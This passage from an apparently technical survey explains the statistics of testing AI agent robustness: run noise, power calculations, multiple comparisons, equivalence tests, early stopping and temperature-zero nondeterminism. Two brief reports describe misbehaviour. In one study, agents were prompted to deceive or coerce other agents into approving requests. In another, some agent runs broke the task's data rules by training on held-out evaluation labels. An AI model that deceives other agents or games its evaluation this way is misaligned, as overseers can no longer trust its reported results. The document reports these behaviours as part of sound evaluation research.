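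The nine runs are enough to show that scores are noisier than the threshold, but not to detect a 5-point difference, which would take about 15 runs per configuration at that noise level. Thirty runs bring the detectable difference down to about 3.4 points. More runs also narrow the confidence interval for a single score. Across the twelve models, the median width of the 95% interval was about 5 points with three runs, 3.2 with ten and 1.9 with thirty.

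### More tasks or more runs

For a claim about a wider class of tasks, V (the variance of the true effects) counts as well as W (the summed within-task variances). With K runs per condition, Miller's formula for the required number of tasks is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)²(V + W/K)/Δ²

The table applies it to the 6-point gap, with V = 0.01 and W = 0.22 as before.

| Runs of each task per condition | Tasks needed | Total runs per condition |
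|---|---|---|
| 1 | 502 | 502 |
| 2 | 262 | 524 |
| 5 | 118 | 590 |
| 10 | 70 | 700 |
| 50 | 32 | 1,600 |
| unlimited | 22 | – |

Adding tasks reduces every part of the variance, so if tasks are free to obtain, the design that needs the fewest total runs for a given precision is to run as many tasks as possible once each. Repeating each task a few times adds little to that total while run noise dominates. For example, five runs of each of 118 tasks require only 18% more runs than one run of each of 502. The extra runs needed grow quickly once K, the number of runs per task, exceeds W/V, where the remaining run noise equals the task-sampling noise. W/V is 22 in this example, and even unlimited runs beyond that point would reduce the standard error by less than a third.

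Miller's example has more variation between tasks because it compares two different models. On 198 questions, increasing the answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6. For two versions of one model, whose task-sampling noise was a sixth of their run noise, Wang calculates that averaging 36 answers per question would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its value with one answer.

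Repeats help much less when a perturbation affects some tasks far more than others. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) measured score changes over 27 independent lineages of harness revisions, which correspond to tasks in a robustness test. The changes had a standard deviation of 11.9 points, so the study could detect an average change of about 6.7 points after a small-sample correction (6.4 by the normal approximation). In its power analysis, unlimited repeats would lower the detectable change only to 5.9 points if run noise had a standard deviation of 4 points, as in repeated runs of one harness, but to 2.1 points if run noise were 8 points. Both calculations used the same observed spread, and only repeated runs could show how much of it was noise.

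Preparing a task costs money, because someone has to write the task and its grader and check that the perturbed version is still solvable. Let r be the cost of preparing one task divided by the cost of one clean run plus one perturbed run. The most economical number of runs per condition is √(rW/V). In the example, this is about 5 when r = 1 and about 15 when r = 10. An existing benchmark costs nothing to prepare, so an evaluator with a small budget should run every task once, then spend whatever is left on repeats.

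*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reaches the same order of priorities for a single accuracy score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in that score, so the paper's planning method added questions first and varied the prompt only after the questions ran out. Repeated runs help more in a paired robustness test, where run-to-run noise is usually the larger part of the variance.

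Tasks don't all need the same number of repeats. *Position* (2025), which argues for grounding evaluations in a theory of capability, recommends Neyman allocation, which gives each question a number of samples proportional to the standard deviation of its results. Those standard deviations aren't known in advance, so the procedure estimates them by sampling every question a few times, then allocates the remaining samples accordingly. In the earlier version of the 25-task example where only ten tasks had mixed results, concentrating the runs on those ten would give the same precision with 40% of the runs.

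But a short pilot can make a variable task look stable. A task with a success probability of 0.75 succeeds twice in a two-run pilot 56% of the time. When that happens, it gets no further runs, and its estimate stays at 1. If it succeeds once and fails once, it gets many more runs, which pull its estimate toward 0.75. Averaged over all pilots, the estimate is about 0.84. Evaluators can avoid this bias by using the pilot only for planning and giving every task some fresh runs afterwards.

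The framework in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed budget between tasks and repeats, and uses disagreements between runs of the same task to bound the error. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it gave narrower intervals than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations. Both methods used 1,100 outputs per configuration, and the median reduction in width was 31%. These results are for single scores, so the reduction could differ for the difference between two scores.

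### Several perturbations and several agents

Robustness tests often compare many perturbations with one set of clean runs. Suppose each task has K runs under each of m perturbations and K_c clean runs, and runs are equally noisy in every condition. The variance from run noise in each gap is then proportional to 1/K + 1/K_c, and the total number of runs per task is mK + K_c. For a fixed total, this variance is smallest when K_c = √m × K. The clean condition gets more runs than any single perturbation because each clean run reduces the noise in all m gaps.

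With twelve perturbations, √m is about 3.5. A test with one run in each condition uses 13 runs per task. Using three clean runs instead of one raises the total to 15, an increase of 15%, and cuts the run-noise variance in every gap by a third. The gaps also become less correlated, because the clean runs they share contribute a quarter of that variance instead of half.

Comparing two agents' gaps involves four success rates instead of two, which doubles the variance if the agents are equally noisy. On 500 tasks with σ = 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two gaps takes 18 runs per condition for each agent, or 72 benchmark runs in total, compared with 18 in total for a single 2-point gap. For claims about a wider class of tasks, pairing by task offsets some of the added variance when the perturbation lowers success most on the same tasks for both agents.

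Researchers often compare agents without this calculation, noting only that one agent's drop is significant and the other's isn't. Suppose agent A drops by 6 points and agent B by 3, each with a standard error of 2.3 points. Only A's drop is significant, but the difference between the two drops is 3 points with a standard error of 3.3, which is too small relative to its standard error to conclude that B is more robust.

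Testing many combinations of model and perturbation also produces false findings. Ten models under twelve perturbations make 120 cells. If no perturbation had any effect, about six cells would still be significant at the 5% level, roughly three of them as drops. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%. For 120 tests, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 3.53 standard errors, and each cell needs about 2.4 times as many runs for the same power. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/120, the next with 0.05/119, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

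A study of influence between agents illustrates how this correction makes small effects harder to detect. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) prompted one agent to persuade, deceive or coerce another, for example into approving a request it had grounds to reject. As in a robustness test, they compared these runs with baseline runs without the prompt. The experiment had 216 cells, one for each combination of six influencing models, three target models, four environments and three kinds of influence. Before running the experiment, they simulated it using variances from a pilot and calculated the smallest effect that each analysis would detect with 80% power after a Bonferroni correction.

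| Analysis | 100 runs per scenario and arm (points) | 40 runs per scenario and arm (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One cell, three scenarios | 13–14 | 22 |
| One cell, two scenarios | 17 | 28 |
| One cell, one scenario | 24–25 | none below 40 |
| One environment, 18 model pairs pooled | 4–7 | 5–10 |
| Three environments, all pairs pooled | 2 | 3 |

The 40-run column allows for discarding runs in which the influencing agent did not follow its instructions. With 40 runs, a cell with one scenario could not reliably detect an effect below 40 points. Without the correction, that threshold would be about 22 points, by the normal approximation and with the pilot's baseline approval rate of about 5%. Smith and colleagues therefore based their conclusions for the filtered runs on the pooled estimates.

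Pooling estimates an average effect, in which opposite effects can cancel out. When agents negotiated a meeting time, the pooled effect of persuasion in the filtered runs was +0.02 on an outcome scale from 0 to 1, but the effect for individual pairs of models ranged from −0.50 to +0.39. An evaluator who wants to know which model is fragile to which perturbation needs enough runs to test each combination separately, or must choose a few combinations in advance and correct for multiple comparisons only among those.

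Smith and colleagues also used each set of baseline runs for all three kinds of influence, with 100 runs in every arm. The √m rule gives about 173 baseline runs for every 100 treated runs, but with only three treatments, dividing the same total number of runs that way would have reduced the variance by just 7%.

### Showing that an agent is robust

A non-significant gap does not show that an agent is robust. With paired single runs, the 95% interval in the 100-task example ran from −3 to 15 points, which is compatible with both no effect and a severe one. An evaluator could make any agent's gap non-significant by running fewer tasks.

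An equivalence test assumes that the perturbation has a meaningful effect unless the data show otherwise. The evaluator first chooses a margin d, the largest drop that would not matter in practice, and then tests whether the data rule out a drop that large. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), checks separately that the true difference is above −d and below +d. The evaluator concludes equivalence if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −d and +d.

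*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applies this method to the closely related claim that a compressed model performs as well as the original. An audit of 16 published claims of this kind found none with a numerical margin stated in advance. Singh also shows that a small difference in scores can be weak evidence for such a claim. In one experiment, two compressed versions of the same model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, but 9.1% of the answers changed from correct to wrong between them and 8.5% from wrong to correct. Singh calculates that certifying a margin of 2 points with that much disagreement would take 2,730 problems.

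The formula behind this number is n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × D/d², where D is the share of items on which the two versions disagree and d is the margin. The number of questions required therefore depends on how often the versions disagree, not on how hard the questions are. For a 2-point margin, testing a typical compressed model takes 2,164 questions from MMLU but only 749 from GPQA, a harder science test on which the model's answers change less often. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions required.

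The value 0.84 is right for a one-sided claim that the drop is smaller than the margin, and most robustness claims are of this kind. It is too small for Singh's two-sided test because both halves of the test must succeed. If the true difference is zero, the formula gives about 60% power instead of the intended 80%. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 corrects this and raises the requirement by about 39%.

For repeated agent runs, V + W/K replaces D. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a perturbation lowers success by less than 5 points. If the perturbation has no average effect and V and W are as in the earlier example, the test needs 569 tasks with single runs or 134 tasks with five runs per condition. If the perturbation actually lowers success by 2 points, the true drop is only 3 points below the margin, and the test needs 371 tasks with five runs per condition. In the first example, with single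 runs on 25 tasks at a success probability of 0.7 and a perturbation that does nothing, the smallest margin the agent would meet 80% of the time is 32 points.

A drop can also be both statistically significant and small enough to ignore. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, set a margin of 10 points for the difference between the two languages, to match the tolerance of its difficulty levels. All twelve models that scored above the floor met this margin after a Holm correction. McNemar's test still detected differences of at most 4.8 points for four of them. Reporting only the significance tests would have made these four models look sensitive to language, even though the differences were less than half the margin.

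### Stopping early

Agent runs are expensive, so evaluators are tempted to check the results as they arrive and stop once the gap is significant. This makes false positives more likely, because each check is another opportunity for random variation to cross the significance threshold. If the perturbation has no effect and the evaluator applies an ordinary 5% test at five equally spaced points, the probability of a false positive is about 14%. With ten checks it is about 19%, and it keeps rising with more. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated 1,000 survey experiments with no effect and computed a p-value after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary p-values produced far too many false positives, while a test designed for continuous monitoring kept the false positive rate below 5%.

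A rule fixed in advance solves the problem. The simplest allows one interim look, halfway through, and requires a p-value below about 0.029 instead of 0.05, both then and at the end. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) offers more flexibility by converting any ordinary test into one that permits a look after every observation. At each look, the procedure calculates the probability that the full-sized test would reject the null hypothesis if the remaining data showed no effect. It stops when that probability passes a set threshold.

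The sequential probability ratio test is older and needs a specific alternative. After every run, it updates the ratio of how well two hypotheses predict the results so far, and it stops when the ratio passes an upper or a lower limit. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses it to check whether an agent's success rate has fallen from 90% to 80%. A test of fixed size would need about 109 runs, whereas the sequential test needs about 52 on average if the agent is unchanged. (The paper gives 34 for an agent that has fallen to 80%, but Wald's standard approximation gives about 53.)

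This version tests one success rate against a fixed standard, so it does not measure a gap. For paired single runs, an evaluator can apply the same method to the tasks whose outcomes differ between conditions. If the perturbation has no effect on average, half of those tasks should be losses. The evaluator chooses a larger share in advance, such as 65%, that would count as harm.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes stopping when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. Its software package, optstop, uses Bayesian intervals, whose interpretation does not depend on when data collection ended. Even with these intervals, someone who stops as soon as one excludes zero will find too many false effects. Stopping on precision mostly avoids this because a large gap is not itself a reason to stop. It requires running tasks in random order and keeping the model the same throughout the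 evaluation.

How many tasks an evaluator can skip depends heavily on the benchmark. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed complete public results in many random orders to see how much of a benchmark was needed to decide which of two agents scored higher. The decision rule gave a verdict only if at least 95% of bootstrap resamples agreed and the finished tasks covered every group, such as each code repository, roughly in proportion. A share of the benchmark counted as enough if the wrong-verdict rate was at most 5% and at most a quarter of comparisons remained unresolved.

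By this standard, 15% of the tasks were enough on AppWorld, a benchmark of app use, and 25% were enough on *τ-bench*. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and even 95% was not enough on the smaller SWE-bench Lite. On both SWE-bench benchmarks, the rule's verdicts were seldom wrong, but it left too many comparisons unresolved. With 25% of the Verified tasks, it left 94% of comparisons unresolved, partly because of the coverage requirement. On SWE-bench Lite, 35% of the tasks were enough to test whether one agent led by more than 10 points, rather than by any amount.

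These shares do not apply directly to robustness tests. Huang compares different agents, whose scores often differ by more than 10 points, while many perturbation gaps are smaller. The replay also treats each recorded outcome as fixed, so it counts a comparison as settled when the partial result agrees with the full one, even if a rerun would change the full result.

The order of the tasks also matters. Running the cheapest quarter of the *τ-bench* tasks first used only 11.5% of the cost, but it always missed the required mix of task domains and led to the wrong verdict in four of the five comparisons where one agent led by more than 5 points. In a robustness test, cheap tasks tend to be short, with few tool calls, so a randomly injected fault will often miss them. An evaluator who stops after the cheap tasks would probably underestimate the gap.

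## Run noise measured in repeated runs without perturbation

The planning formulas require a value for run noise, and evaluators who have not yet run anything must use someone else's estimate. Several research groups have run agents on unaltered tasks enough times to provide one. Their benchmarks range from one task to 500 and their scoring rules differ, so their figures need some conversion before they can be compared.

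### Ten runs of each configuration on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 trajectories of coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In each task the agent has to resolve an issue reported in a real software project, and automated tests decide whether it succeeded. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it fine-tuned for coding agents, and Devstral-2 is a coding model with 123 billion parameters. One scaffold, nano-agent, is the team's own minimal design, which none of the models could have seen in training. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features and was used to train DeepSWE-preview.

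Each of the six pairings ran the whole benchmark ten times at its recommended temperature and ten times at temperature zero, and scores varied even at temperature zero. The table covers the runs at the recommended temperatures. Its last column is 500 times the squared standard deviation, which is the implied average within-task variance.

| Model | Scaffold | Mean success rate | Standard deviation of one run (points) | Implied within-task variance |
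|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 1.4 | 0.10 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 1.5 | 0.11 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% | 1.1 | 0.06 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% | 1.5 | 0.11 |

In each of the twelve groups of ten runs, the best run beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 31.6% to 37.0%. These ranges overstate the error in a typical comparison, because a range grows with the number of runs. Ten draws from a normal distribution span about 3.1 standard deviations on average. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent differ by 1.7 points on average, and by more than 4.2 points about once in twenty comparisons. Differences of this size can produce the improvements of 2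 or 3 points that many papers report from single runs, but they are far too small to explain the 29 points that Devstral-2 loses when it moves from nano-agent to R2E-Gym.

Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. A measured value of 1.5 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from 1.0 to 2.7, so some of the differences between rows of the table are probably due to chance. Bjarnason and colleagues cite separate experiments on the same benchmark by Shen and colleagues, who found a median of 1.2 points.

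The measured standard deviations can be checked against the paper's pass@5, the probability that at least one of five runs succeeds, and pass^5, the probability that all five do. Pass@5 minus pass^5 is the share of tasks expected to have mixed results in five runs. This share is 37% for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym (52.9% minus 15.5%) and 27% for Devstral-2 in nano-agent (76.2% minus 49.1%). A task with success probability p has mixed results in five runs with probability 5p(1 − p) × [1 − p(1 − p)], which is between 3.75 and 5 times the within-task variance p(1 − p). The mixed shares therefore imply a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 points for DeepSWE-preview, compared with a measured 1.5, and 1.0 to 1.2 points for Devstral-2, compared with a measured 1.1.

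The prediction assumes that tasks vary independently, so the agreement is a useful check on that assumption. If something such as server load raised or lowered scores across a whole run, the overall scores would vary more than the noise in individual tasks implies. These two configurations show little sign of such an effect.

### How one early difference becomes a different solution

Bjarnason and colleagues also measured where two runs of the same task first differ. In nano-agent, the median position was the fifth token after the shared prompt for DeepSWE-preview and the ninth for Qwen3-32B. The runs typically split within the first 1% of the trajectory.

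Such a split can matter, as in one pair of Qwen3-32B runs at temperature zero. The task was to make Django's Paginator class, which divides long lists into pages, work with Python's ordinary loops. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with "search for the Paginator class" and the other with "check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file, whose location it had assumed, while the second searched a whole directory. The first edited the right file but put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the syntax, and it failed. The second examined the surrounding code more carefully and solved the task.

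A changed word alters the probabilities of later words, but at first the runs differ only in phrasing. Once the phrasing leads to a different tool call, the tool returns different text, and the model has different information about the problem in each run. Both scaffolds keep the whole conversation in the model's input, so the difference stays there until the end. Many production agents summarise their history instead, and the team left the effect of that for later work.

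Bjarnason and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration. Most early splits don't change the outcome. Nearly all runs split within the first 1%, yet about 63% of DeepSWE-preview's tasks in R2E-Gym would have the same outcome in all five runs. An agent can reach a correct fix, or fail, by many routes. The team expects longer tasks to amplify the divergence but did not test this by comparing tasks of different lengths.

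Early divergence limits what an evaluator can learn by comparing a perturbed trajectory with a clean one. The fifth token comes before any tool call, so the two runs have usually diverged by the time a tool fault occurs. Differences after the fault may be unrelated to it.

### Fifty-two runs of one task

*Identical Runs, Different Results* repeats a single task many times. The agent gets a working program that trains a classifier to predict whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and edits the program to improve the predictions. The score is the classifier's AUC on a million flights that the agent never sees. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a late flight above a punctual one, so guessing scores 0.5. Three agents (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) ran 52 times on each of two models, with the same prompt, data, computing budget and type of machine.

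The average scores of the six pairings ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a difference of 0.0095. Runs of the same pairing typically varied by more than that, with a median standard deviation of 0.0107. Very little of this variation between runs came from scoring, since the choice of test flights contributes a standard error of about 0.0005 and retraining a delivered program from scratch changed its score by about 0.0002.

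The researchers then took three runs from each of two pairings on the same model, compared the averages, and repeated this for every possible choice of runs. The weaker pairing came out ahead in 28 to 44% of cases, about what noise of this size should produce. The difference between two three-run averages has a standard deviation of 0.0107 × √(2/3), or 0.0087, while the widest gap between two agents on one model was 0.0053. If the differences are normally distributed, the weaker agent comes out ahead 27% of the time at that gap, and the rate approaches 50% as the gap shrinks.

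Comparing single runs can rank two models wrongly even when the difference between them is well established. Replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3 raised the average by 0.0091, or 7.1 standard errors, but the smaller model still scored higher in 28% of comparisons between one run of each.

Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven highest-scoring, broke the task's data rules, for example by training on labelled data meant only for evaluation. The figures above exclude these ten runs. Including them raises the median standard deviation by a quarter, to 0.0133, but barely changes the spread between pairings. A robustness test needs the same exclusion rule in both conditions, since a few such runs can noticeably increase the measured noise and a perturbation could change how often they occur.

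Some of the remaining noise seems to come from differences in how much of the computing budget each run used. Within pairings, runs that used more tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55, although this does not show that forcing an agent to use more would help. The study covers one task with a continuous score, so its standard deviations do not convert into points of success rate. The ratio of noise to the differences of interest applies more readily to other evaluations.

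Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, found a similar ratio on four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. They varied the information given to the agent, its use of reasoning, the instructions to check its own answer, the time limit and the model size, giving 432 configurations per task. About 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. This share is high given how much the configurations differed. Some agents received a full recipe for the task and others only its description, and the largest model had eleven times as many parameters as the smallest. The figure excludes runs that submitted nothing or did no better than a trivial answer.

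### Small benchmarks and noisy graders

Most robustness tests use far fewer than 500 tasks. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* reports ten evaluations of one unchanged harness on 20 games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the agent must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit. The mean score was 48.5, with a standard deviation of 3.99 points and a range of 43.4 to 55.4. Scores on single games varied much more, with a median standard deviation of 18.8 points. Dividing that by √20 gives 4.2, close to the observed 3.99, so here too the noise averages out roughly as it would if it were independent across games.

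The harness originally scored 53.6, the second highest of the ten results and 5 points above their mean, so that evaluation alone would have overstated its performance. The improvement over an earlier version was still real, because that version scored 20.4 and all ten results were far higher.

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) ran one coding agent five times on each pairing of 16 scenarios with two simulated users, one neutral and one mildly rude. Of the 32 pairings, 15 passed the formal checks in all five runs, one never passed, and 16 passed in some runs but not others. Readers can calculate the noise directly from the published counts.

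| Passes in five runs | Combinations | Estimated within-task variance of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 |

The run-to-run variance in passing averages 0.13 over all 32 combinations of scenario and user. This is slightly above the median on SWE-bench Verified, but with only 32 combinations, a single run's pass rate has a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Podivilov and colleagues describe the run-to-run variance as low, based on a quality index that averages the formal checks with five scores from a language-model judge. That index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100, so it is much more stable than the pass rate alone. Comparing the neutral user with the rude one would test robustness, but with one run of each scenario per user, run noise alone would give the difference in pass rate a standard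 deviation of about 13 points.

When a language model grades the runs, some of the noise comes from the grader. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the grader's noise separately in *MM-ToolSandBox*, using 258 scenarios in which an agent reads images and calls tools. They ran each of two agents three times from start to finish, and also had the grader score one fixed set of trajectories from each agent three times.

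| Model | Standard deviation of complete reruns (points) | Standard deviation of repeated grading (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 | 0.95 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

A complete rerun includes a fresh judgment, so its variance should equal the grader's variance plus the variance from the agent and the simulated user. For GPT-5.4, subtracting the grader's variance leaves a standard deviation of 0.75 points for the agent and user. For Kimi 2.6, the grader's noise is larger than the total, which can only be an estimation error. Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. The 95% interval runs from about half the measured value to six times it. Ma and colleagues conclude that both sources of noise are small, but their data are also compatible with the standard deviation of 2.2 points that Wang's rule of thumb would give for an agent with a success rate near 42%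 on 258 tasks.

The grader's noise implies that roughly 3 to 5% of trajectories would get a different verdict on a second grading. Evaluators can reduce this part of the noise by grading each trajectory several times, which costs far less than running the agent again. However, repeated grading does not reveal a consistent bias. In a sample of 100 trajectories, the judge passed 34 and the majority of three human experts passed 44. If the judge were stricter with perturbed trajectories than with clean ones, the difference would become part of the gap, however many times it graded them.

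### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues tested the 165 questions of GAIA, which require reasoning and tools at three levels of difficulty, and 50 questions from FRAMES, which require an agent to combine facts from several documents. They ran each question 64 times, enough to measure its success probability well. They summarise the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the between-task variance divided by the sum of the between-task and within-task variance. An ICC near 1 means the tasks differ in difficulty and each gives nearly the same result every time, while an ICC near 0 means almost all the variation is between runs of the same task.

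The within-task variance follows from the published figures, as the variance between tasks times (1 − ICC)/ICC.

| GAIA level | Model (with web search) | Accuracy | ICC | Within-task variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.09 |

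At level 3, the ICC doubles from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which Mustahsan and colleagues interpret as a gain in consistency, but the within-task variance (the run noise) also doubles. GPT-4o fails nearly every question at this level, so its results vary little, and its low ICC means only that this small variance comes mostly from chance. The score from a single run on the 26 level 3 questions has a standard deviation of about 4 points for GPT-4o and about 6 for GPT-5. The ICC describes how well a single run separates hard tasks from easy ones. To estimate the error in a paired gap, evaluators need the within-task variance, which the paper also recommends reporting.

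The ICC is too high when there are few runs per task. For GPT-4o at level 3, it was 0.43 with two runs and 0.30 with 64. The formula does not subtract the run noise that remains in the task averages, so with two runs it counts half the within-task variance as differences in task difficulty. This error alone would produce an ICC of 0.69 for GPT-5 at level 3 with two runs, and the paper reports 0.686.

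### Converting noise between benchmark sizes

The median on SWE-bench Verified implies a within-task variance of 0.11. If tasks vary independently, the score from a single run of 25 tasks then has a standard deviation of 6.7 points, and the difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of 9.5 points. The table gives the same conversion for every study that scored more than one task with a fixed number of repeats.

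| Source | Within-task variance | One run of 25 tasks (points) | Difference of two such runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues, median | 0.11 | 6.7 | 9.5 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, lowest and highest | 0.02–0.16 | 3.1–8.0 | 4.4–11.4 |
| Podivilov and colleagues | 0.13 | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, GAIA | 0.04–0.09 | 4.2–6.1 | 5.9–8.7 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, FRAMES | 0.06–0.10 | 5.0–6.5 | 7.1–9.2 |
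| *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* | 0.03 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Ma and colleagues | 0.01–0.04 | 2.2–3.9 | 3.2–5.5 |

The last two rows are low because partial credit on ARC-AGI-3 makes each game's score less noisy than a pass/fail verdict, and because the values for *MM-ToolSandBox* rest on three runs. In the other rows, most values for a difference between two single runs fall between 6 and 10 points. Run noise should therefore produce 8-point gaps fairly often in an evaluation of 25 tasks with one run per condition.

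The conversion assumes that the smaller benchmark has the same mixture of tasks as the larger one. In *AgentLens*, all the noise comes from the 16 combinations with mixed results. A benchmark of only those 16 would have a within-task variance near 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 12 points, but the conversion predicts 9. A benchmark of only the 15 combinations that always passed would have shown no noise. Designers often drop tasks that every agent solves or that none can solve, which makes the remaining tasks noisier on average.

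Borrowing a noise value also fails when the agent changes. The within-task variance cannot exceed p(1 − p), where p is the overall success rate, so an agent with a 95% success rate has a variance of at most 0.05. In the *cua-speedrun* results described earlier, GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on only two of 50 desktop tasks, which implies a within-task variance of at most 0.012, or noise of about 2 points on 25 tasks. Borrowing the value of 6.7 points from the weaker models on SWE-bench Verified would overstate the noise threefold. It is just as easy to understate the noise, because a strong agent may succeed only some of the time on many tasks in a new, harder benchmark.

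Scaling a noise estimate from a small benchmark to a large one can also underestimate the noise, because a disturbance that affects a whole run, such as an overloaded server, does not average out over tasks. A disturbance that shifts every score by about 1 point would be hard to detect among the 6.7 points of noise on 25 tasks, but on 500 tasks it would raise the standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.8 points.

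Two clean runs of every task are enough for a rough local estimate of within-task variance. A task with success probability p changes outcome between two runs with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the share of tasks that change estimates this variance. In the *ReFold* reruns, seven of 50 tasks changed in one configuration and eight in another, which gives 0.07 and 0.08. The *REFLEX* rerun, with 15 changes in 100 tasks, gives 0.075. All three are close to the values for GAIA and FRAMES.

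### When the perturbation changes the noise

These studies measured noise only in the clean condition, but a perturbation can change the noise as well as the average. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.95 on each of 25 clean tasks and 0.70 on each perturbed one. The within-task variance rises from 0.05 to 0.21, and the score gap between one clean run and one perturbed run has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An evaluator who assumed the clean noise applied to both conditions would expect 6 points. If the perturbation instead lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.05, the same assumption overestimates the standard deviation, giving 14 points instead of 11.

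Clean reruns and the average gap are not enough to determine how much the measured gap varies between runs. Suppose an agent always solves all 25 clean tasks, so clean reruns show no noise. One perturbation makes five of the tasks impossible and leaves the rest unaffected, while another gives every task an independent 20% chance of failing in each run. Both produce an average gap of 20 points. The measured gap is exactly 20 points in every run under the first perturbation, but under the second it has a standard deviation of 8 points, which only repeated perturbed runs can reveal.

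## Experiments that fix temperature, seeds and other sources of randomness

Repeating runs averages out noise but costs money. An evaluator might instead try to remove the noise by setting the temperature to zero, fixing the seeds, and giving both conditions the same machines, tool responses and faults. Some of these controls make the measured difference between conditions more precise. Setting the temperature to zero is the simplest, but it improves precision little and can change how well the agent performs.

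### Why temperature zero does not make runs identical

Rounding errors depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers, but that does not explain why the order would change between two runs of the same model on the same input. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the change to parallel hardware. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, spreads its work over many threads, which can execute in a different order each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) quotes this explanation and rejects it, because a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times produces exactly the same result each time, down to the last bit, and the other operations a model needs to generate text are just as repeatable.

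The order of the additions depends on the batch size, which varies with server load. With a large batch, each GPU core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then adds the parts, which changes the rounding. A server that received the same set of requests twice would repeat its output exactly, but no single user controls which requests the server receives.

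Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen3 model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores by running four models at temperature zero in twelve configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They ran each configuration in three number formats. BF16, a common choice for serving models, keeps 7 binary digits of a number's fraction, while FP16 keeps 10 and FP32 keeps 23. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve configurations, in percentage points, on the 30 problems of the AIME'24 mathematics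 competition and on MATH500.

| Model | AIME'24: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | MATH500: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The largest standard deviation, 9.2 points, is about the same as that of the percentage of heads in 30 fair coin tosses. This estimate is rough because it comes from only twelve configurations (the 95% interval is about 6.5 to 15.5 points), and part of the spread could be a consistent difference between machines. Even so, setting the temperature to zero did not make this model's score on a small benchmark reproducible.

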